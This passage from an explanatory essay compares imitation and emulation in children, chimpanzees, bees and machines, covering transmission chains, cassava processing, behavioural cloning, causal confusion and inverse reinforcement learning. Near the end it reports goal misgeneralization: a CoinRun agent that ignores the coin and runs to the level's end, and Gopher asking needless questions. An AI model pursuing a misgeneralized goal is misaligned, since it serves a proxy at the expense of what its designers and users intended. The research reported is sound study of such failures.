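V(own) = (1 − θ) × V(observed) + θ × [1 − V(observed)]

If θ is 0, the learner copies the demonstrator, and if θ is 1, the learner does the opposite. Even with this addition, imitation described people's choices less well than a model in which people worked out what food each machine gave and then applied their own tastes. Collette and colleagues call the second model inverse reinforcement learning, after the engineering method of inferring rewards from behaviour. The full calculation was too complex to run, so they used a simplified version.

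The two approaches differ most over the machine in the middle. Suppose the demonstrator likes crisps best, then raisins, then olives. The learner has the opposite ranking and values olives at 1, raisins at 0.9 and crisps at 0.

| Machine | Crisps / raisins / olives | Demonstrator's choices, as a value | Reversed value | Value using the learner's own tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
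| Y | 20% / 60% / 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Z | 10% / 20% / 70% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

Both approaches rank the machines correctly, but reversing the demonstrator's choices places Y halfway between the others, while inferring the machines' contents shows that Y is nearly as good as Z. People varied a lot in how often they chose the middle machine, and inferring the contents explained this variation better than reversing the choices did.

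In the fishing game, people knew what each boat caught and had to infer what the demonstrator wanted, whereas here they knew the demonstrator's goal and had to infer what each machine gave. A choice depends on both what the demonstrator wants and what the options give, so learners can work out one only if they know something about the other. For example, someone who sees a stranger pick an unfamiliar dish cannot tell whether the dish is mild or the stranger likes hot food.

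Another solution is to copy only people with similar tastes. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) had 150 adults collect coloured gems on a grid after watching two computer-controlled players. One of the players earned points from the same colours as the participant. When the gems were hidden, 63 of 72 people followed the player with the same preferences. Most also followed that player when all the gems were new and participants hadn't been told their values (50 of 72 on one level and 55 on the next).

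Copying a like-minded player when facing an unfamiliar choice is a form of imitation, but it starts from an inference about what that player wants. It works only if the similarity extends to the new choice. The evidence that participants made this inference is imperfect, because they may have thought one player was better at the game, although the instructions said both were equally capable. Many participants also said afterwards that they had chosen at random at some point.

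### A different body

A demonstrator and a learner may also differ in what they can physically do. Emulation can deal with this because, in the planning step, the learner looks for the best of its own actions. The chimpanzees that saw a person raise a peanut by pouring water from a bottle had no bottle, but some reached the same result by spitting.

The inference step has to use the demonstrator's abilities instead. Occupied hands, like a missing boat, explain why someone chose an odd method. In the head-touch experiment, as Subiaul describes it, the adult pretended to be cold and wrapped a cloth around her upper body, hands included, before switching on the light with her forehead.

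Bayes' rule shows why it could be reasonable for infants to copy her more often when her hands were free. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the light works only with a head touch. If a hand would work too, an adult with free hands might still use her head 5 per cent of the time. Seeing her use her head raises the chance that the head is necessary to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05), or 83 per cent. If the cloth keeps her from using her hands, she would use her head either way, so the chance stays at 20 per cent.

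Infants can behave as this calculation suggests without doing anything like it. An imitator would get the cloth case wrong because it records only that the adult used her head, and it would fail completely if its body could not perform the movement.

### Cheap copying and flexible copying

Emulation works better under most of these changes, but it requires more work because the learner has to consider possible goals, know how the world responds to its actions and then plan. Vélez, Wu and Cushman (2022), in *Representational exchange in social learning*, describe social learning as a trade-off between reducing computation and producing flexible results. On this view, a person may copy closely simply because it takes little computation and works well enough.

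This trade-off can affect what people pass on as well as what they copy. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) had 1,093 people play another fishing game, in which they chose a bait, caught a fish and left written advice for later players. The players formed 12 separate groups, each with six generations. Players did not know that advice from those who had chosen better baits was more likely to reach the next generation.

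In half the groups, each bait caught the same fish in every generation. In the other half, the baits swapped fish between generations, while the value of each fish stayed the same. Advice about which bait to use would then be wrong for the next generation, but advice about which fish to aim for would still be right.

By the last generation, 96 per cent of messages in the stable groups mentioned a bait and only 24 per cent mentioned a fish. In the changing groups, 79 per cent mentioned a fish. Nobody had told the players that the baits might change, so they had not designed this difference. The researchers attribute it to selection, because players who received useful advice did better and were more likely to have their own messages passed on.

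The changing groups also kept mentioning baits, in 80 per cent of their final messages. Most of these messages explained which bait caught which fish, but this information was often out of date by the time anyone read it. Choices improved over the generations in the stable groups but showed no reliable improvement in the changing ones. A goal alone may therefore be flexible but not enough for success, especially if it comes with an outdated explanation of how to reach it.

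Copying that takes little effort does not always prevent a learner from becoming flexible later. Vélez and colleagues argue that people can come to understand causes by starting from practices they have copied. The model-based learners on Keßler's grid did a simple version of this. Copying led them to useful places, where their experience gave them a more accurate record of the grid than a model-based learner built up alone. Keßler and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why overimitation might suit humans better than chimpanzees, if humans plan more, but this is speculation because they simulated neither species.

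### When to copy an unexplained step

The trade-off can be written as a simple rule for a single step. This is an illustration, and no experiment described here tested it directly. A learner should copy an unexplained step when

p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the step matters, *L* is the loss from leaving it out if it does, and *c* is the effort of performing it. Suppose the food in Horner and Whiten's puzzle box is worth 10 points and pushing the rod into the top hole takes effort equivalent to 1 point. The learner should copy the push if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it matters.

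| | Chance the step matters | Expected loss from omitting it | Cost of copying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | 30% | 3 points | 1 point | Copy |
| Clear box | 2% | 0.2 points | 1 point | Omit |

The learner's goal and the demonstrator's movements are the same with both boxes. Only *p* changes, because the clear box lets the learner see the barrier. A learner that has already used the clear box should also have a low *p* for an opaque box that otherwise looks the same, which fits what Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees did. But *p* can also rise even if the box stays the same, for example if a knowledgeable teacher includes the step on purpose.

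The rule as it stands does not fit children and adults who copy even when the box is clear. One could add a social benefit *s*, such as pleasing the demonstrator or following a convention, so that people copy when p × L + s > c. But *s* could account for any amount of copying, so the extended rule explains little unless someone measures *s* separately.

Copying a step that probably does nothing is still sensible if skipping it could cause a very large loss. If a step in preparing cassava has a 2 per cent chance of mattering, and skipping it when it matters loses 1,000 points, the expected loss from skipping it is 20 points. The cook should therefore keep the step even if it takes 19 points of effort.

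The rule treats each decision separately, but a learner who will use the same box many times can leave the step out once and see what happens. With the opaque box, a learner who copies the step *N* times loses *N* points. Leaving it out on the first try carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the 10 points and having to perform the step on every later try, for an expected loss of 0.3 × (10 + *N* − 1). The experiment is worthwhile if the learner expects to use the box at least four times. This assumes that the learner can tolerate a failure and that the failure shows up at once, as it does when a box fails to release its food but not when a meal makes people ill weeks later.

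## Passing on a skill through its method or through its product

Most experiments on imitation and emulation involve one demonstrator and one learner. But a skill that outlives its inventor has to pass through many learners, and small losses at each step can add up. Each new learner may be able to pick up the skill by studying the finished product, or may need to watch someone make it.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost several skills in the nineteenth century, although they remembered the products. Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012) recount in *Social learners require process information to outperform individual learners* that an epidemic in 1820 killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The community customarily buried these objects with their owners, so the remaining examples soon disappeared. People knew what a kayak was but not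 how to build one, so they did without kayaks for more than 40 years.

### Chains of learners

Psychologists study this process with transmission chains. One learner watches a demonstrator, then performs the task in front of a second learner, who performs it in front of a third, and so on. Each handover represents a generation. Frederic Bartlett used the method in 1932 to see how stories changed as people retold them.

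In *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006) combined a chain with a two-action test. Chimpanzees could get food from a box by either lifting or sliding a small door. The researchers trained one chimpanzee to lift the door and another, from a different group, to slide it. A second chimpanzee from each group then watched, tried the box alone and, after getting food ten times, became the next demonstrator.

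The lifting chain reached six animals and the sliding chain five, counting the two trained ones. Every learner used the method it had seen. The only exception to the chains' methods was one demonstrator in the sliding chain, who lifted the door once. Her observer saw the lift and most of her many slides, and then only slid the door.

Six other chimpanzees received the box without a demonstration. Two lifted the door, one slid it and three failed, so a chimpanzee could discover either method alone. If the nine learners in the chains had each chosen between the two methods at random with equal odds, the chance of all nine matching their demonstrator would have been 1 in 512. Three-year-old children gave the same result in two chains of eight, although children who had seen no demonstration discovered lifting and sliding equally often.

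Horner and colleagues estimate that six generations of wild chimpanzees would span about 90 years, but in the experiment each handover took about a day, so the animals had little time to forget the method or discover the other one. The researchers don't claim that the chimpanzees imitated. A learner could have copied how the door moved, much as Tomasello suggested for the twisted bolt. Or the demonstration may have guided the learner's exploration towards one of two methods it could have found anyway.

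These chains show that a method can last, but they don't show whether learners need to see it in use, because every learner saw it. The method also couldn't improve, since lifting and sliding worked equally well. Other researchers have therefore given people something to build and varied whether they saw the building process or only the finished product.

### When the finished product is enough

Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked 700 people in 70 small groups to make paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. New members gradually replaced old ones. Depending on the group, people could watch others fold their planes, receive teaching or only look at finished planes. The planes improved in all these conditions, so seeing the finished product was enough for a group to improve.

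Paper planes are easy to emulate because the creases show where the maker folded the paper, and because many people have made one before. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) chose a less familiar task, building a basket to carry rice. Each person had five minutes and 13 kinds of material, including string, newspaper, skewers and rubber bands. The experiment had ten chains of six people in each of three conditions, and ten more people each made six baskets alone.

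| What people could learn from | Last basket carried more than the first | Later baskets that broke |
|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier baskets | 10 of 10 people | 15 of 50 |
| Other people's finished baskets | 8 of 10 chains | 14 of 50 |
| Watching others build | 8 of 10 chains | 10 of 50 |
| Advice from earlier builders | 7 of 10 chains | 1 of 50 |

The amount of rice people carried rose similarly in all four conditions. Those who saw only finished baskets copied less faithfully, changing the materials more from one basket to the next, but they still improved. They knew how much rice each basket had carried, and they changed more when the previous basket had carried little.

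Advice made baskets much less likely to break. Zwirner and Thornton suggest that teachers could pass on what they had learned from using a basket, such as its weak points, which a learner could not see by looking at it or watching someone build it.

Young children can also work from a product. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, children aged four to six built a tripod-shaped tower only if they had seen one, but they could copy the design without watching anyone build it. Improving on earlier work seems harder for them. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, chains of children did not build up improvements in an open-ended construction task.

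### When the product hides how it was made

Derex and colleagues designed a task in which a finished product would not reveal enough about how to make it. They had 120 people build virtual fishing nets in groups of five. Each person made 15 nets, and a program calculated how many fish each net caught. The five people in a group worked at the same time and could learn from one another between attempts, so this was not a transmission chain.

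A net's catch depended partly on the order in which the player had built it. The player had to knot two ropes that crossed at an attachment point before adding another rope, and had to attach thick ropes before thin ones. Two nets that looked identical could therefore perform differently.

Everyone could see how well the other members of their group had scored. In some groups people could also see pictures of the others' nets, and in others they could replay the construction step by step. People who saw the steps did significantly better over the 15 attempts than those who saw pictures or only scores. People who saw pictures did better than those who saw only scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. With eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from seeing pictures.

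Seeing the steps mainly helped people catch up. The best player in each group reached about the same top score in all three conditions, and players who were behind studied the others' nets most.

Derex and colleagues partly built this result into the task by writing the rules about order so that a picture would not be enough. The experiment shows what happens when important steps can't be seen in the product, but not how often this is true of real products.

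Helen Wasielewski found a similar pattern with physical objects in 2014. In her project report, on the grants database Grantome, she describes asking people to build a device from reeds and clay that would hold as much weight as possible. Groups that could watch others building made successively better devices, while groups that saw only finished devices did not.

Zwirner and Thornton note that those groups may also have struggled because, unlike the people who inspected paper planes or rice baskets, they did not know how well the earlier devices had performed. A learner who sees a clay support but not how much it held may copy a bad one, even if its construction is obvious.

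### Testing whether opacity explains the difference

The usual explanation is that emulation works only when people can tell from a product how it was made. This fits the results for paper planes and fishing nets well, but those experiments also used different procedures. In *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, Lucas, Kings and colleagues (2020) therefore compared a product that was easy to copy with one whose construction was hard to work out, in a single study of 624 people.

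Some participants folded a sheet of waterproof paper into a boat to carry marbles. Others made a marble carrier from 30 pipe cleaners, whose fuzz hides how the pieces join. In a pilot study, people could reproduce the boats by inspecting them but needed the maker's help to reproduce the carriers accurately. In the main experiment, chains of ten people learned by inspecting finished objects, watching others build or receiving spoken advice. Everyone had seven minutes to learn from others, partly while building.

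The paper boats improved at about the same rate however people learned. The method of learning did affect the pipe-cleaner carriers, though not quite as the usual explanation predicts. Chains with teaching improved faster than chains in which people watched, but not significantly faster than chains in which people only inspected finished carriers. Watching showed no advantage over inspecting.

Lucas and colleagues suggest that their timing put the watchers at a disadvantage. Each watcher learned a carrier's score before starting to build but saw only part of that carrier's construction, because everyone was given the same seven minutes. People who inspected objects could examine the whole carrier.

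Watching may not be enough to learn a skill, even with a complete view. Zwirner and Thornton cite an experiment with stone tools in which spoken teaching improved beginners' work, but watching an expert or examining the finished tools did not. A beginner can see where the expert strikes the stone without knowing why that spot is a good one. A teacher can explain why and warn against techniques that don't work.

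The opacity explanation therefore holds for products whose construction people can easily work out by looking, where seeing the process added little. Learners need more than the product when it is opaque, but they may need an explanation rather than to watch someone make it.

The same reasoning may apply to animals. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* suggests that New Caledonian crows could pass on designs for tools they make from pandanus leaves without copying each other's movements, because a crow may be able to work out how to make a tool from a finished one.

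### Improving a machine without understanding it

A product can be easy to reproduce even when nobody knows why it works. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, studied this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping rail. People could move a weight along each of its four spokes to make it go faster. The French research organisation CNRS explains that the wheel is easier to turn when the weights are closer to the axle, and that it accelerates more when its centre of mass is higher.

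Each chain had five people, who each made five attempts. They passed on their last two arrangements of the weights and the resulting speeds. Afterwards they judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Derex and colleagues predicted that the wheels would speed up along the chain while people's understanding stayed the same, and their results supported this. Most people developed a simple theory about one of the two factors and overlooked the other.

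In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people and found the same general trend. By the fourth person, the wheels were close to the highest speed physically possible. But they dispute that this result shows progress without causal reasoning, because the experiment measures behaviour rather than thinking. In most chains, people's first attempts were slower than the wheels they had inherited, which suggests that they were testing their own ideas. Another laboratory ran the experiment and concluded that reasoning about physical objects was important.

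People could not see why an arrangement of the wheel worked, but they could reproduce it from its four settings alone. They also learned its speed straight away, so they could keep good arrangements and discard bad ones without understanding them. The fishing nets were opaque in a different way, because people could not tell from a picture of a net how to make another that worked equally well.

### Cassava and delayed harm

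People who remove the cyanide from bitter cassava don't get this kind of fast feedback. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

Boiling the roots takes much less work, reduces the bitter taste, and prevents the stomach trouble that soon follows a meal of badly prepared cassava. However, it leaves enough cyanide to damage people's health over years. A cook who switched to boiling would see her family eat well and conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. In terms of the rule p × L > c, her experience would make her estimate of *p* far too low.

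She can taste the food but can't taste whether it is safe, so by emulating she would reproduce only the part of the result she can observe. Henrich adds that Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in parts of the continent.

A long procedure that nobody understands needs very accurate copying to survive. As an illustration, suppose each learner copies each step correctly with probability *f*, and nobody restores a lost step. The chance that a procedure with *k* steps survives *n* handovers intact is

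f^(k × n)

If each step is copied correctly with probability *f* at each handover, the chance that a ten-step method survives 20 handovers intact is 13 per cent when *f* is 0.99 and 82 per cent when *f* is 0.999. Real communities do better than a single chain because a young cook can watch several older cooks and notice a step that one of them leaves out.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that even someone who copies a method perfectly may not know what to adjust if the original materials run out. But a cook who knows that the washing and waiting remove a poison can check whether a new method removes it too.

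### Do apes copy skills or reinvent them?

Wild chimpanzees also have local skills that last for generations, such as fishing for termites. Some researchers think each animal largely works out the skill for itself instead of copying it. Claudio Tennie and colleagues use the term "zone of latent solutions" for the behaviours that an untrained member of a species could invent alone. In the strongest version of this hypothesis, every skill that apes seem to pass on lies inside the zone. On this view, watching others can still make a skill more common, for example by drawing a young ape to the right objects, but the ape does not learn the form of the behaviour from them.

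Researchers can test whether apes need to copy a skill by giving the materials to apes that have never seen it. If even one ape develops the skill, copying is not necessary. In such tests, untrained captive chimpanzees have developed several behaviours that researchers had previously attributed to copying.

Nut-cracking is a harder case. A chimpanzee has to put a nut on a hard surface, pick up a hammer, raise it and strike the nut. Only a few wild populations do this. Most of the evidence comes from West Africa, but there is also some from a forest in Cameroon, consisting of second-hand reports, sounds and tools. That forest is far beyond a river thought to stop chimpanzee traditions from spreading, so if chimpanzees do crack nuts there, they probably invented nut-cracking at least twice.

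*Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* describes an attempt to answer this question at a British zoo. The researchers first gave twelve chimpanzees nuts and tools without any demonstration, and none cracked a nut with a tool. A thirteenth then joined the group. The researchers gradually showed the chimpanzees more, ending with a person cracking nuts in full view, but still none of the animals used a tool to crack one.

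The result supports neither side, because the chimpanzees neither invented nut-cracking nor copied it. One possible reason is that they were too old. Wild chimpanzees seem to learn the skill between about three and a half and ten years old, while these animals averaged 31 and only one was as young as ten.

Other tests have had mixed results. In 2022 Kathelijne Koops and colleagues reported that when they left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees in Guinea that do not crack nuts, none of them started. In 2021 Elisa Bandini and colleagues reported that some captive orangutans who had never cracked nuts began using hammers to crack them without being shown how. Orangutans can therefore invent the skill, but chimpanzees may acquire it differently.

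Two studies from 2024 examined skills that animals had failed to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in total, a box that dispensed peanuts. To operate it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball inside and close the drawer. None of the chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to use the box.

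Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar solution. No bee discovered this alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward after the first step. Yet 5 of the 15 bees paired with a trained demonstrator learned both steps without receiving that extra reward.

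These results count against the view that animals other than humans can learn from one another only what they could readily invent. They do not rule out invention entirely, since a chimpanzee might have solved the box in a fourth month. They also do not show that the animals imitated, because a chimpanzee could have learned from seeing the ball go into the drawer, and a demonstrator's presence at the blue tab could have drawn another bee to it.

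Some evidence suggests that apes also copy movements in everyday life. Sauciuc and Persson describe a wild chimpanzee that had lost most of the use of its hands to a snare and developed an unusual way of scratching itself. Able-bodied chimpanzees that spent a lot of time with it began scratching the same way. They could already scratch well, so they had no practical need for the new method.

### When faithful copying preserves mistakes

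A learner who copies faithfully keeps harmful or useless steps as reliably as vital ones. The formula for the cassava procedure gives the same result whether or not a step is any good. The important factors are whether learners find out how well the result works and whether they can then change the method.

People often do correct mistakes when they have this information. Lucas and colleagues found that people copied a paper boat more closely if it had carried many marbles, and changed the design more if it had carried few. Random slips can also disappear without anyone judging them. For example, the chimpanzee that had seen the door lifted once and slid many times went on to slide it. A mistake that every demonstrator makes is much more likely to last.

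Knowing how well a design scores may not be enough to lead people to a better one if they have already settled on one that is fairly good. In the fishing-net experiment, people in the same group made increasingly similar nets when they could see one another's work. Even groups with no contact tended to arrive at the same shape, which was not the best one. Participants were paid according to their total catch over all 15 attempts, so trying something different risked a reliable catch.

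Explanations can preserve mistakes too. In the wheel experiment, the theories people passed on were usually incomplete, and Derex and colleagues found that they narrowed what the next person tried. A learner who hears that only the distance from the axle matters has little reason to experiment with the wheel's balance.

A method can also suit the demonstrator but not the learner. Wilkins (2020), in *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens*, describes an experiment in which beginners learned to make stone handaxes with or without spoken instruction. Instructed beginners tended to imitate the expert's way of preparing the stone, which they were not yet skilled enough to carry out, and they struck off thick, inefficient flakes. Uninstructed beginners tended to find their own way to the same goal, and they produced thinner flakes but left more waste.

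Wilkins argues that such variation can be useful. Learners who work backwards from a finished stone tool make more varied shapes by more varied methods than learners who watch the tool being made. Most of these variations may be no better than the original, but a community that copied every step perfectly would have no alternatives when its usual stone ran out.

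## Machines trained on human demonstrations

Behavioural cloning teaches a machine a method without the reason for it, because the training data record what a demonstrator did in each situation but not what the demonstrator wanted. A cook can similarly know every step of preparing cassava without knowing that the steps remove cyanide. A machine trained this way can do very well in familiar situations and still go badly wrong in unfamiliar ones.

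### How small errors build up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write behavioural cloning as a search for the policy with the lowest average penalty:

π̂ = argmin over π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*)

Here π* is the demonstrator's policy, and d(π*) is the mix of situations the demonstrator encounters. The penalty ℓ(s, π) could be 1 if the learner's action in situation *s* differs from the demonstrator's, and 0 otherwise. E stands for the average.

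Once the machine acts for itself, its own actions determine the situations it faces. If a person demonstrates driving by keeping to the middle of the lane, the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. A machine that drifts slightly therefore has fewer examples to learn from, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

If the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's situations, the classic bound on its total cost J over T steps is

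J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a learner that never gets back on track after its first mistake. A longer task gives the learner more chances to make that mistake and more steps to spend off track afterwards. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it spends an average of about 5 steps off track in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A learner that recovered at once would average 0.1 mistakes in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

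In Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, the learner acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reached. The learner then trains on these answers as well as the original demonstrations. Its shortfall relative to the demonstrator now grows roughly as uTε, where *u* is the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

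The model-free follower on Keßler's grid failed for a similar reason once the expert left.

### The revised bound

For years the T² bound seemed to show that learning from recordings alone was much worse than learning with a demonstrator who could be consulted during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the gap is smaller. They analysed behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. Developers commonly train language models with this loss.

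Their bound concerns reward rather than cost. Up to a constant, the learner's shortfall is at most

R × log|Π| / n

R is the largest total reward available, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The older analysis had an extra factor of T, the number of steps in the task. Without that factor, the shortfall doesn't depend on the task's length if R stays fixed. If every step can earn a reward, so that R equals T, the shortfall grows with T instead of T².

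A simple case shows why the length of a run may not matter. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and a candidate policy would depart from the demonstrator at some point in 10 per cent of runs. The chance that it matches the demonstrator throughout 50 demonstrations is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. This chance is the same for runs of 100 steps or 10,000, because the 10 per cent figure applies to whole runs.

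The result requires that one of the candidate policies match the demonstrator exactly and that the learner use the same rule at every step. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random and every step can earn a reward, the squared dependence can return. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that performance did not get worse as tasks got longer. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

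Learners may often be unable to match the demonstrator outside the laboratory. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, found that plain behavioural cloning solved the standard benchmarks when the learner could represent the demonstrator's policy. They argue that those benchmarks therefore miss the harder problems of real driving and robotics. For example, a human driver may respond to something the car's camera cannot capture, and then no policy based on the camera can match the driver exactly.

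Robots also choose from a continuous range of movements, which can be much harder than choosing a word or a chess move. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even if small disturbances would die out on their own. In their proof, the demonstrations do not reveal which of two systems the learner is controlling, and a correction that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would not match the demonstrator.

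This is a worst case for learners with smooth, simple policies, so it does not contradict the good results with the walking robot. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies could avoid the problem in systems that are stable on their own, for instance by committing to several actions at a time. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. The worst case also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if it uses only the same recordings.

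### The car that brakes when its brake light is on

More demonstrations may not help much if the learner picks up the wrong cue. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two machines that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered.

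Drivers usually brake for several moments at a time, so in most of the recorded pictures where the driver is braking, the brake light on the dashboard is already on. A machine trained on pictures that include the dashboard can predict the driver well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, however, the light stays off until the machine brakes, so the machine may not brake for a pedestrian. A machine trained without the dashboard has to use the view of the road, and it drives better.

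De Haan and colleagues gave some learners an extra piece of information, the previous action, in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games. In the games, it appeared on the screen as a symbol. The learners with this information predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted unseen demonstrations better than learners without it but scored lower when they played.

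The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A machine given its recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without that information, but it drove only about half as far. It averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other machine, although the counts varied widely. A low error rate on recorded demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a machine has learned what the demonstrator was responding to.

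To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the task and favoured those that earned the most reward. This took only tens of attempts on the two simplest tasks. They also tried asking the demonstrator about situations where different subsets led to different actions, which helped on the simple tasks but not on the Atari games. Both methods need information that the recordings do not contain, either rewards from the task or further answers from the demonstrator.

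Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. The learner in these experiments has access to all the relevant variables, so with enough data covering every situation it would learn the right policy. They attribute the problem to a feedback loop in which the machine brakes by mistake, detects that it has just braked, and brakes again. They propose using a simulator to correct for the difference between the learner's situations and the demonstrator's. This can work only if the demonstrations include at least a few examples of every situation the learner will reach.

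The two sides predict much the same failures, and their dispute has not led to a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls these problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning". So far, each kind of confusion has needed either its own fix or a demonstrator on call, which is expensive.

### Is this overimitation?

Causal confusion resembles overimitation because in both cases the learner fails to separate what matters in a demonstration from what merely accompanies it. It most closely matches the automatic causal encoding explanation of overimitation, in which a child mistakes a useless step for part of how the box works.

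But the child in a puzzle-box experiment performs an extra action and usually still gets the toy, whereas the car performs the right action in response to the wrong cue and may crash. Seeing inside the box helped Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees leave out the useless step, but adding the dashboard to the car's input made it drive worse. The chimpanzees could apply what they knew about tools and barriers, while the car had only the correlations in its recordings. A child may also tap a box to please an adult or follow a rule, even while thinking it silly, and the car has no comparable motive.

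*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer machine counterpart. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer works out an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. In every example, the computer first asked the user for the values of two unknown letters. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, the model often asked a needless question first, such as "What's 6?"

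Asking is an unnecessary step here, as in overimitation, and this is clear from the sum itself. But all ten examples included questions, so none showed that the computer could skip asking. The instructions did say to give the answer once all the values were known.

### Many goals for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, is the machine counterpart of goal emulation. A common version assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to take a course of action the more reward it brings:

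P(course of action) ∝ e^R(course of action)

The demonstrator can then make occasional mistakes without ruling out the right goal.

Inferring a goal from behaviour is difficult because many goals fit the same behaviour. Suppose someone starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at the right-hand end, and always walks right until they reach the coin. The table shows some rewards that would explain this, and what each would lead a machine to do if the coin were at the left-hand end.

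| Possible reward | Coin on the right | Coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for reaching the coin | Walk right | Walk left |
| 10 points for reaching the right-hand end | Walk right | Walk right |
| 1 point for each step to the right | Walk right | Walk right |
| No points for anything | Anything will do | Anything will do |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under the usual assumptions about how demonstrators choose. Some of it is harmless; for example, doubling every reward in the table would not change the best route. Watching the demonstrator in more settings can remove much of the rest. If the demonstrator walks left when the coin is on the left, the second and third rewards no longer fit the behavior.

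### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more observation cannot remove. It arises because people do not always choose what is best for them. A machine then has to infer the person's reward R and also their planner *p*, which is the way they turn what they want into actions. The two together produce the person's policy:

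p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The person in the corridor might want the coin and plan well. They might hate the coin and always choose the worst action by their own standards. Or they might want nothing and walk towards coins out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour wherever the coin is, so moving it does not show which is correct.

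Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is often not the right one. A machine that already has a full description of the behaviour can add a few words to get "this person wants to do exactly what they do". A realistic account of the person's goals, biases and lapses would be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation gives another that is about as simple but has the opposite goal.

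Without assumptions about the planner, a machine cannot rule out a reward under which its policy would lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them.

The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because how simple an explanation looks depends on the language used to write it. Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well in practice on many clearly defined problems, and they note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

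Meltzoff's 18-month-olds must have made some assumption of this kind when they pulled apart the dumbbell that had slipped from an adult's hands. If they had thought that adults always succeed at what they try to do, they would have concluded that the adult wanted to let go.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A machine can also end up with the wrong goal even when nobody asks it to infer one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a machine for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the machine still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

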